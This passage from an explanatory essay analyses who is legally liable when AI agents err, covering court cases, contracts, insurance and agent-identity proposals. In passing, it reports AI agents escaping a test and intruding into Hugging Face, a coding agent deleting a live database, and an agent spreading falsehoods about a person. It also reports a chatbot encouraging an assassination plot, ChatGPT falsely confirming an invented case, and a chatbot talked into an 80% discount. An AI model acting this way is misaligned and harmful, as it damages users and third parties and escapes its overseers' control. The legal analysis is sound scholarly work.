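The ruling is a preliminary injunction, so it stops the claims without compensating the publishers, and Google can appeal. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on this kind of liability and cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. But the Frankfurt claimant lost because the summary turned out not to be false, so the courts agree less than that list implies. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court,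 whose view will carry more weight than the Munich court's.

Under this approach, the refund agent's messages count as the retailer's own. If the agent tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a kettle and she waits until day 50, she can argue that the retailer misled her, much as Air Canada misled Moffatt.

A Chinese court has held that a chatbot's promise to pay a user wasn't a binding offer, because an AI isn't a person. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that didn't exist. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and advised him to sue. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost. According to City News Service, the court held that an AI cannot make "legally recognized expressions of intent". Beijing Review (2026) reports that the court regarded the promise as an algorithmic output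 and not a contract.

The premise that software has no legal standing helped both the customer in Canada and the company in China. The facts of the two cases also differed. Moffatt asked a seller about its own fares and spent money because of the answer, while Liang wanted to enforce a promise that no sensible developer would have authorised. A retailer whose agent had offered a customer double her money back could still use Liang's case in its defence.

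### Carelessness

A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, broke it and so caused her loss. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an AI bill, explains that a defendant breaks the duty by creating an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm. Telling the refund agent to count from the order date would probably break the duty, since anyone who had read the returns policy would have seen the mistake.

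The ten miscounts a month are different, because accepting a small, known risk of error may be reasonable. If the developer, designer and retailer can all show they took proper care, a negligence claim fails. Courts in many countries are also reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses in negligence cases, unless the defendant had a special relationship with the victim, as Air Canada had with a customer asking about its fares. The coffee machine's owner should therefore rely on her contract.

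What counts as proper care changes as people learn what AI agents can do. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that lawyers will come to see cyber incidents caused by AI agents as a foreseeable risk, so companies using advanced agents will need reasonable protective measures. In July 2026, OpenAI could say that its agents had escaped through unknown flaws, but a company that ran a similar test without monitoring today would find it much harder to call an escape unforeseeable.

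### The defence that California bars

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, enacted through AB 316 and in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

The retailer therefore can't defend itself by saying that the agent refused a claim on its own. It can still argue that the customer lost nothing because she broke the machine herself, that no reasonable test would have revealed the fault in the agent, or that the designer should share the blame.

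The barred defence had posed little threat to plaintiffs. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), legislative staff knew of no defendant who had succeeded with it and cited Air Canada as one that had tried. They also stressed that plaintiffs must still prove every part of their case.

The version of the bill that both committees analysed contained the ban but not the exceptions. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system. The Assembly committee quoted another committee's view that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. The final text, however, expressly allows evidence about foreseeability.

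A California statute bars defendants from arguing that an AI acted by itself, but not from making the nearly identical argument that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. Under the statute, the AI can't be the one to blame. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, also refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. But the statute doesn't help a customer in a negligence case if she can't show that anyone was careless.

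### Agents and employees

An employer is liable for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their jobs, even if it trained and supervised them well. If a retailer's clerk carelessly harms a customer at work, for example, the retailer is liable. This rule applies only when an employee has committed a wrong, and the law doesn't treat software as capable of committing one. A retailer that replaces the clerk with an AI agent might therefore escape liability for some mistakes that it would once have paid for.

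Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, he says, companies could replace writers, lawyers and doctors with cheaper AI systems and also avoid paying for the systems' errors.

The legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for the American Law Institute's current restatement of agency law, thinks agency law doesn't fit AI agents. A legal agent is a person who agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control, with a duty of loyalty. Agents can be liable for losses, so they need assets of their own. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) quotes DeMott's conclusion that an AI agent is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues instead for adapting agency law step by step as real problems arise, because nobody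 can design a complete set of rules for AI agents in advance.

DeMott does see a use for one part of agency law, apparent authority. Suppose the refund agent approves a $450 refund despite its $200 limit, which the customer can't see. If the retailer has presented the agent as able to settle claims, and the customer reasonably believes it can settle hers, the retailer would have to pay.

Apparent authority assumes that the customer sees two parties, an agent and the company behind it. Mik doubts that customers do, since someone dealing with a shopping bot on Amazon's website probably thinks she is just talking to Amazon. Mik adds that if the AI is a tool, its user is liable anyway, so the doctrine is unnecessary. This argument is persuasive for the $450 refund, which a court could treat as the retailer's own decision.

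The doctrine's requirement of reasonable belief still usefully limits what customers can extract from an agent. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa describes a social media post about a small British business whose chatbot had no authority to give discounts. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading it to offer 80% off, then ordered goods worth thousands of pounds, and the business cancelled the order. Someone who has to work that hard for a discount has good reason to suspect that the company never meant to offer it.

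Full legal agency would also affect what a company counts as knowing. The law treats a principal, the person an agent acts for, as knowing the relevant facts that the agent knows. If 40 customers told the refund agent that their coffee machines gave them electric shocks, and it paid each refund without alerting anyone, the retailer would count as having known about the danger. DeMott thinks such a rule could simplify lawsuits. Mik objects that the rule was made for human knowledge, and that no one can easily extract what a neural network has stored. Her objection is strong for facts that a model learned in training, but much weaker for 40 messages in the retailer's own log.

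A company that supplies software can be a legal agent, although the software itself can't. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it wasn't his prospective employer. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. That would make Workday the employers' agent, and Maynard Nexsen explains that such an agent falls within the definition of "employer" in the federal discrimination statutes.

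The case is at an early stage, and nobody has yet proved any discrimination. In 2025 the court provisionally allowed a nationwide group of applicants to pursue the age claim together. HR Dive (2026) reports that in March Lin refused to dismiss that claim but dismissed some claims under California law, giving the plaintiffs a chance to restate them. By June Workday had to face California claims as well, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday denies the allegations and says its tools aren't trained to use or identify race, age or disability.

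Lin's reasoning matters for the four-step argument because it is based on delegated authority. If the refund application refused older customers more often, and a statute on consumer discrimination had similar wording, a court might treat the designer as the retailer's agent. The customer could then sue the designer as well as the retailer, which would remain liable because principals are normally liable for what their agents do for them.

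The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has moved responsibility from a supplier to its users. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant away from Amazon's site. The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August.

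The act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without permission. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) reports that the court held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", and so couldn't be the one accessing Amazon's computers. The court decided that the user was accessing them. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that this is because the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity and gets instructions back, but only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The result might have been different if Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon directly or Perplexity had exercised more control.

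At the hearing, one judge asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a news report on Stockopedia. The court didn't need an answer, because it only had to identify the person using the tool. It also limited its ruling to access under the anti-hacking laws and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. FindLaw reports that on 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case.

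Eric Goldman, who publishes the blog on which McCarthy's article appeared, asks what this means for users, since Amazon might now sue them instead. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate users' access through its terms of service. The retailer that gave the refund agent its task is in a similar position to those users. A company has the resources to find out what its agent is allowed to do, but a shopper who asks an assistant to buy a kettle probably won't read the website's terms first.

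A buyer may not see the terms that her AI assistant accepts for her, such as when it ticks a box agreeing to a 14-day refund period. Cripps (2026) explains that under UK law, a seller's terms bind an online buyer only if the seller did enough to bring them to the buyer's attention. Mondaq describes how her consent may be spread over several moments, including her first instruction, her saved settings and the final payment. The seller could argue that she chose to let the assistant agree for her, and she could argue that nobody showed her the 14-day limit.

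### Defective products

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took every reasonable care. This rule would suit the ten miscounts, where nobody was careless, but whether it applies depends on what kind of loss the victim has suffered and whether software counts as a product.

American courts have been unsure whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her claims about the app's design go ahead as product liability claims. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

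The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software and AI systems. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely.

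The directive doesn't cover the $180, because it compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses. But if the agent told the customer to open the coffee machine and reset a switch, and she got an electric shock, she could claim her medical costs from the designer as the maker of the application. She could perhaps also claim them from the developer as the maker of a defective component. The designer might argue that bad advice is information, which the directive's preamble says is not a product. Courts will have to decide whether that exclusion, which seems aimed at things like e-books, also covers an AI agent's advice.

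Only individuals, not businesses, can claim under the directive. Brinsa recounts that in April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, tried to fix a login problem by deleting storage that held the company's live database. A European company in that position would have to rely on negligence or its contract with the supplier.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue for carelessness. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault, and victims usually have to show how a system they can't inspect harmed them.

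### Crimes without a guilty mind

Criminal law is less flexible, because most serious crimes require a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines an AI agent that pursues a lawful goal by unlawful means and hires people through online job platforms to carry out parts of the plan. Each person does something that looks harmless and doesn't know about the rest, and the user asked for nothing illegal. The agent planned the crime, but the law doesn't recognise it as having a mind, so it's possible that nobody is guilty.

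AI agents already offer people paid tasks on a website called RentAHuman. One listed task was to bring a cold Pepsi to the door of a club in Barcelona. That errand was harmless, but an agent could use the same arrangement to have someone collect a package or photograph a building for a crime.

Krook also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, whom an English court sentenced in 2023 for a plot to kill the Queen with a crossbow. Chail had told an AI companion about his plan, and it had called the plan wise and told him he could succeed. A person who said the same would probably have been guilty of encouraging the crime. The judge accepted that the chatbot's words had played a part but did not decide whether the AI or its maker was to blame.

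Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers liable for large-scale harm to the public. This would ensure that someone could be convicted. But if a person only collected a package, and nobody intended the plan it was part of, convicting her would make her a moral crumple zone. Strict liability is easier to justify when it results in a payment than when it results in a criminal record.

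### Authors and lawyers

Professions often avoid these problems by requiring a named person to accept responsibility in advance. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, expects every author of a paper to agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Since 2023 it has told journals not to list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot can't be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. This rule applies the four-step argument. It excludes AI systems however much of the paper they wrote, and the human authors are accountable for the whole paper.

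Courts also hold lawyers responsible for AI errors in their filings. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The other had signed the filing without reading the cases. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He also criticized the lawyers for continuing to defend the cases after the court questioned whether they existed.

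The lawyer who merely signed had both the authority to stop the filing and the time to look up a few cases, so punishing him is less harsh than it may seem. The reviewer who must approve a refund every 12 seconds does not have both. If law firms begin to file hundreds of AI-written documents a day under one partner's name, courts will still have someone to punish, but the rule will be less effective at preventing invented cases.

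In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, an English regulator, approved a law firm built around AI. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reports that the firm has won in court. The regulator approved the firm rather than licensing the software as a lawyer, and the firm's named solicitors remain accountable for what the software produces.

### Losses that nobody has to pay for

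A legal right does little for customers who don't use it. Moffatt argued the case without a lawyer and won C$812 fifteen months after first applying for the refund. Many customers would give up sooner over $180, and the retailer would keep their money.

Other people may have no claim, even when everyone knows which agent did the damage and who was using it. Suppose a rental office closed for a day because PocketOS's database was missing, and a temporary worker there lost her wages. She has no contract with PocketOS or with the companies that made the coding agent, and nobody made a false statement to her, so she can't sue for breach of contract or misrepresentation. Claims for negligence and for a defective product would probably fail too, because her loss is purely financial.

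The situation is worse when nobody knows whose agent it was. Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, has worked with Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph to develop a way of sorting such cases. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), he explains that people have long had to decide who pays when a dog bites. He classifies AI agents by how dangerous they are and whether they are domesticated, meaning that a responsible party controls them.

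| Type of agent | Danger | Responsible owner | Weinstock's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | Air Canada's chatbot |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | An AI system used by the military |
| Fox | Low | No | A coding agent that spread falsehoods about a person who had rejected its work |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet |

The framework works well for agents with owners. The law can leave low-risk agents (Pomeranians) to ordinary claims like Moffatt's and impose stricter rules on dangerous ones (pit bulls), much as some courts already hold the owners of dangerous animals liable without fault. The refund agent is a Pomeranian while its limit is $200, but it would be closer to a pit bull if the retailer let it pay out $50,000 at a time, since Weinstock considers access to money a major source of danger.

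The wild categories are less clear because they combine agents that have no owner with agents whose owner is hiding. Weinstock's fox closely resembles the agent that attacked Shambaugh, but somebody set that agent up. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) presents the intrusion into Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but those agents belonged to OpenAI, which makes them escaped pit bulls. Neither incident shows that ownerless agents are common.

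Weinstock expects true wolves to appear in two ways. Agents may delegate to other agents through so many layers that no one can trace a harmful act back to a person. Even if the victim finds the person who started the chain, she may be unable to show that anything this person did caused her loss. Alternatively, someone may start an agent and forget about it, leaving it running after its task has lost its purpose. That agent has an owner who was arguably careless, but the victim has to find them.

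One of his suggestions is a digital equivalent of a dog collar, which would identify an agent's owner. A bank's website could refuse any agent without one. This would reduce the number of hidden owners, for the same reason as the register that Leibo and colleagues propose. It would be less effective against an ownerless agent (a "wolf") that steals another agent's collar or attacks a website that doesn't check for one.

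Weinstock also raises the possibility of giving AI agents a legal status similar to a corporation's, so that victims could sue the agent itself. Some US states have already ruled this out. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting personhood to AI, animals and parts of the natural environment. These laws prevent an owner from presenting the agent as the proper defendant, which protects the retailer's customers. They don't specify who should pay when the agent has no owner.

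A victim in Idaho may be able to recover her loss from an AI agent's money, if someone can find it, even if the agent is not a legal person. US courts already hear forfeiture cases against cryptocurrency itself without deciding that the currency is a person, and legislators could create a similar procedure for an ownerless agent's funds. If the agent has spent or hidden the money, she will be paid only if she had insurance or the state has set up a fund for such victims.

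## Contracts and insurance: who pays for an AI's mistake

The companies that supply and use an AI agent have usually agreed in writing, before it handles its first claim, who will pay if it makes a mistake. These contracts don't bind the customer with the broken coffee machine, who never signed them, so the retailer still owes her $180 and she keeps any product liability claim she may have. But they largely determine whether the retailer can recover its losses from the companies that supplied the agent.

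### Developers' terms

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google leave the customer to judge whether a model's output is good enough to use. The customer here is the company that holds the account, which could be the retailer or the designer.

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, the retailer must decide whether the model's outputs suit the task and where a person should review them. It must also warn its users not to rely on the model's factual claims without checking, so it would have to tell shoppers to double-check what its agent says about dates. That warning might help the retailer in a case like Air Canada's, but it wouldn't cancel a refund the retailer owes under its own policy.

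Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, the customer decides what access and authority to give agents, is "responsible for actions they take", and must provide oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences. The customer has this duty whether its reviewer gets three minutes or 12 seconds for each claim.

Google Cloud's service terms of July 2026 make the customer "solely responsible" for what its agents do. Google promises to pay if content generated by its models infringes someone's intellectual property, but under the terms an agent's actions don't count as generated content. Google may therefore cover the claim if a retailer's agent writes a product description that copies a competitor's. But if the agent copies the competitor's photographs onto the retailer's website, Google could argue that this was an action and the promise doesn't apply.

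An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. All three developers offer one for intellectual property claims, with exceptions, but none offers one for wrong decisions.

| Developer and date of terms | Limit on most other claims | Limit for trial features |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Amount paid in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | No liability |
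| Google Cloud, July 2026 | Set in a separate agreement | $25,000 or the agreement's limit, whichever is less |

Anthropic's limit for trial features is in its *Service Specific Terms*. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks contracts, says in its summary *OpenAI Business Terms* that OpenAI's later terms still limit claims to the amount paid in the past 12 months.

Under the May 2025 agreement, customers also indemnify OpenAI. If a third party sues OpenAI over an application that a customer built, the customer must pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages. If shoppers sued OpenAI over the refund agent's refusals, the designer or the retailer could have to pay.

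If the designer holds the account, the retailer has no contract with the developer and can claim only from the designer, whose terms may be no more generous. IPsoft, a software company, doesn't guarantee that its AI features are accurate and tells customers to verify every output. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software contracts that repeat Anthropic's warning about factual claims almost word for word. Each company passes the duty to check outputs to its customer, ending with the retailer.

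### The refund case in numbers

Suppose the agent's instructions misstate the returns policy, and it refuses 400 valid refunds of $120 before anyone notices. The retailer owes those customers $48,000. If a quarter of them complain, the retailer pays $12,000 and keeps the $36,000 it owes the other 300, so it gains from the mistake.

If the retailer searches its logs and repays everyone, it pays $48,000. Suppose it has its own account with the developer at $2,000 a month, under a contract that caps the developer's liability at 12 months' fees. The developer would then pay at most $24,000, and the retailer would pay the rest.

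In practice the developer would probably pay nothing. It supplied the model "as is", and somebody else wrote the instructions. The retailer also owed its customers the $48,000 before the agent refused anything, so repaying them leaves it no worse off than if the agent had decided correctly. The retailer's actual losses are the staff time spent finding the 400 customers and perhaps some future sales. Anthropic's terms exclude liability for lost profits, and OpenAI's do in most cases.

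The cap matters more if the agent makes the opposite mistake and approves 400 refunds of $120 that the policy doesn't allow. The retailer loses $48,000, which it can't easily recover from customers who did nothing wrong. The table shows how different contracts would divide that loss. The two rows in which the developer pays apply only if the retailer has already proved the developer liable.

| Contract | Retailer bears | Supplier pays |
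|---|---|---|
| No supplier is liable | $48,000 | Nothing |
| Developer is liable up to 12 months' fees | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Developer is liable, but for a trial feature with a $1,000 cap | $47,000 | $1,000 |
| Designer has promised to cover errors in its instructions, without a cap | Nothing | $48,000 |
| Designer has made the same promise but has only $10,000 | $38,000 | $10,000 |

The designer's indemnity makes the largest difference, and it puts the loss on the company that wrote the faulty instructions. The retailer would have to negotiate for it and would probably pay more for the software. The retailer would also need to know whether the designer could afford to pay, which may depend on the designer's insurance.

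### Exclusions in ordinary policies

A general liability policy pays when a business injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as defamation. Insurers long covered AI risks without mentioning them, which the trade calls "silent AI". According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are now covering these risks explicitly or, more often, excluding them.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the analytics company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that insurers widely use. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes three optional exclusions for generative AI that ISO introduced in January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising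 injury, and CG 35 08 applies to separate policies for products and completed work.

The exclusions define generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. This clearly includes the model behind the refund agent. The exclusions are less clear about how closely an injury must be connected to the AI. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) removes cover for harm "arising out of" generative AI, so an insurer and a retailer could disagree about whether it applies when a clerk repeats the agent's bad advice over the phone.

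*Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that insurers have gone from "discussing to implementing" the exclusions, and the insurance broker Gallagher says in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 is starting to appear on policies. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the insurance start-up Testudo, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the exclusions immediately. But Testudo sells cover to companies that lose theirs, so he had a business interest in widespread adoption.

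The exclusions don't affect the 400 refusals or the 400 overpayments, because general liability policies don't normally cover purely financial losses. They would matter if a customer got an electric shock from following the agent's advice. Suppose her claim is worth $60,000 and the retailer's policy requires it to pay the first $5,000. The insurer would pay the other $55,000 if the policy had no exclusion, but with CG 40 47 the retailer would have to pay the full $60,000. If the retailer doesn't have the money, the customer may have to settle for less.

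Some exclusions are broader. The insurer Berkley has introduced one that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". If it is read literally, the retailer could lose its cover because a supplier had used AI without telling it.

### Policies written for AI

Testudo planned to launch a policy at the end of 2025 through Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Independent Agent reports that the policy would cover injury, property damage, defamation, intellectual property claims and accidental disclosure of data, as well as financial losses that an AI's errors cause third parties. Testudo expected to sell it to companies that use other firms' AI, for example to run customer service chatbots or automate tasks. Munich Re and Armilla also offer cover for generative AI.

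The retailer could therefore insure itself against a case like Moffatt's, in which a customer spends money because of something the agent said. The refund example fits less well. The 400 overpayments are the retailer's own loss, not a third party's. The 400 refused customers are third parties, but an insurer would probably object to paying their refunds, since the retailer would then keep money it owed them. The policy might still cover further losses, such as overdraft charges customers incurred while waiting for their money.

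The policy also covers only claims that customers make while it is in force. If the retailer cancels the policy in June and a customer sues in August over a mistake the agent made in May, the retailer may not be covered.

The designer couldn't buy this policy. For now, Testudo has decided not to insure developers or companies that customise a model for a specific application, because technology errors and omissions insurance already covers them. According to Fenwick, that kind of insurance used to cover AI implicitly. If the designer's insurer adds an AI exclusion at renewal, only the designer's own assets will back its promise to the retailer.

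### Records of who owns an agent

Contracts and insurance are useful only if the victim knows whose agent caused the loss. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a digital identity for AI agents that other parties can check automatically. One part identifies the model, a second tracks how the agent normally behaves, a third proves that the agent is the one it claims to be, and a fourth, delegation, connects it to an owner.

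1. The agent has an identifier linked to a public key and a private key. Anyone can look up the public key, but only the agent can use the private one.
2. The owner issues a certificate that names the agent and sets out what it may do and until when.
3. Before a transaction, the other party sends the agent a new message, which the agent signs with its private key.
4. The other party uses the public key to check the signature, then reads the certificate to see who owns the agent and whether the transaction is within its limits.

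In one of the paper's examples, an owner called Alice lets a trading agent make trades of up to $50,000 during 2025. The refund agent's certificate could name the retailer and set a limit of $200 for each refund. A swindler's copy of the agent would fail the third step because it wouldn't have the private key.

A limit on each transaction wouldn't have prevented the 400 overpayments, since each was below $200. A monthly ceiling might not have either. If the agent properly approves $500,000 in refunds a month, the retailer would have to set the ceiling above that, and an extra $48,000 could easily go unnoticed. No spending limit would catch the wrongful refusals, because the agent spends no money when it refuses a refund.

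The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the owner can pay. Ramil and colleagues write that delegation ties collateral to an agent's actions in advance, but the data they list for this part of the identity are the owner's identifier, proof of ownership, the delegation certificate and its dates, with no deposit or insurance policy. Alice's $50,000 is the most her agent may trade at once, and she doesn't have to set that amount aside. If she has $3,000 and the agent causes a loss of $50,000, the victim can use the record to identify her but will recover $3,000 at best. She could also give ten agents the same limit. A bond of the kind proposed for agents with their own funds would help, as would a certificate of insurance that the other party could check before each transaction.

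Even finding Alice may be difficult. The proposal lets owners use simple digital identifiers, which people can create without proving their names, so the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh could have registered it and stayed anonymous. The proposal's formal model also treats owners as human users. A company would need an extended model or an employee willing to be listed as the owner, and that employee could become a moral crumple zone.

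### Who could have prevented the error

If the law or a contract requires payment for an error from the party best able to prevent it, that party has a reason to prevent the next one. For the misread returns policy, that party is whoever wrote or approved the agent's instructions, since either could have checked them against the policy in a few minutes.

*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) explains why this may not happen. When a company's rules move from its official systems into instructions for an agent, they can end up without an owner, a version history or tests. The paper calls the resulting backlog of work "rule debt". For example, the retailer might extend its returns period from 30 to 60 days on its website but forget to change the agent's instructions. Hydari and Muzaffar also argue that a company can give work to an outside agent and still be responsible for the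 result. Their paper presents a theory with illustrations, not a study of actual companies, but the developers' terms fit the theory well.

It is reasonable for the retailer to pay for a misread policy, because it knows the policy and can test the agent against it. But it may not have to. When only a quarter of the customers complain, most of the loss falls on 300 people who could not have prevented the mistake, while the retailer gains $36,000. If companies had to search their logs after such an error and repay everyone affected, the retailer would have a much stronger reason to test its agent than if the developer's cap were raised.

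The random miscounts are different because the developer may be able to reduce them for all its customers at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each lose $1,500 a month to the same weakness in a model. Together they lose $1.5 million a month, but few would bring a claim over $1,500. Anthropic's customers can't combine their claims in a class action, because its terms require arbitration and waive that right. The developer still has a reason to improve the model, since customers may leave for a better one, but it pays for very little of the harm.

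Developers have a fair reason to cap their liability. A company that charges $2,000 a month and has never seen the retailer's returns policy can't know whether its model will control $1,000 or $1 million. If it had to cover every loss, it would raise its prices or refuse some customers. This reason is weaker when the developer releases a faulty update, because it could have tested the update and the retailer could not. The developers already accept some liability for copyright claims over training data, which they chose themselves. They could do the same for losses caused by changes to their models.

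Insurers could encourage care by charging careless companies more, but they need to know which ones they are. Testudo promised that its policy would not involve "invasive, time-consuming audits", which makes the policy easier to buy but leaves the insurer with less information for setting the price. An exclusion gives the retailer a stronger reason to be careful, because it has to pay for injuries itself. But a customer who gets an electric shock would then depend on the retailer having enough money to compensate them.
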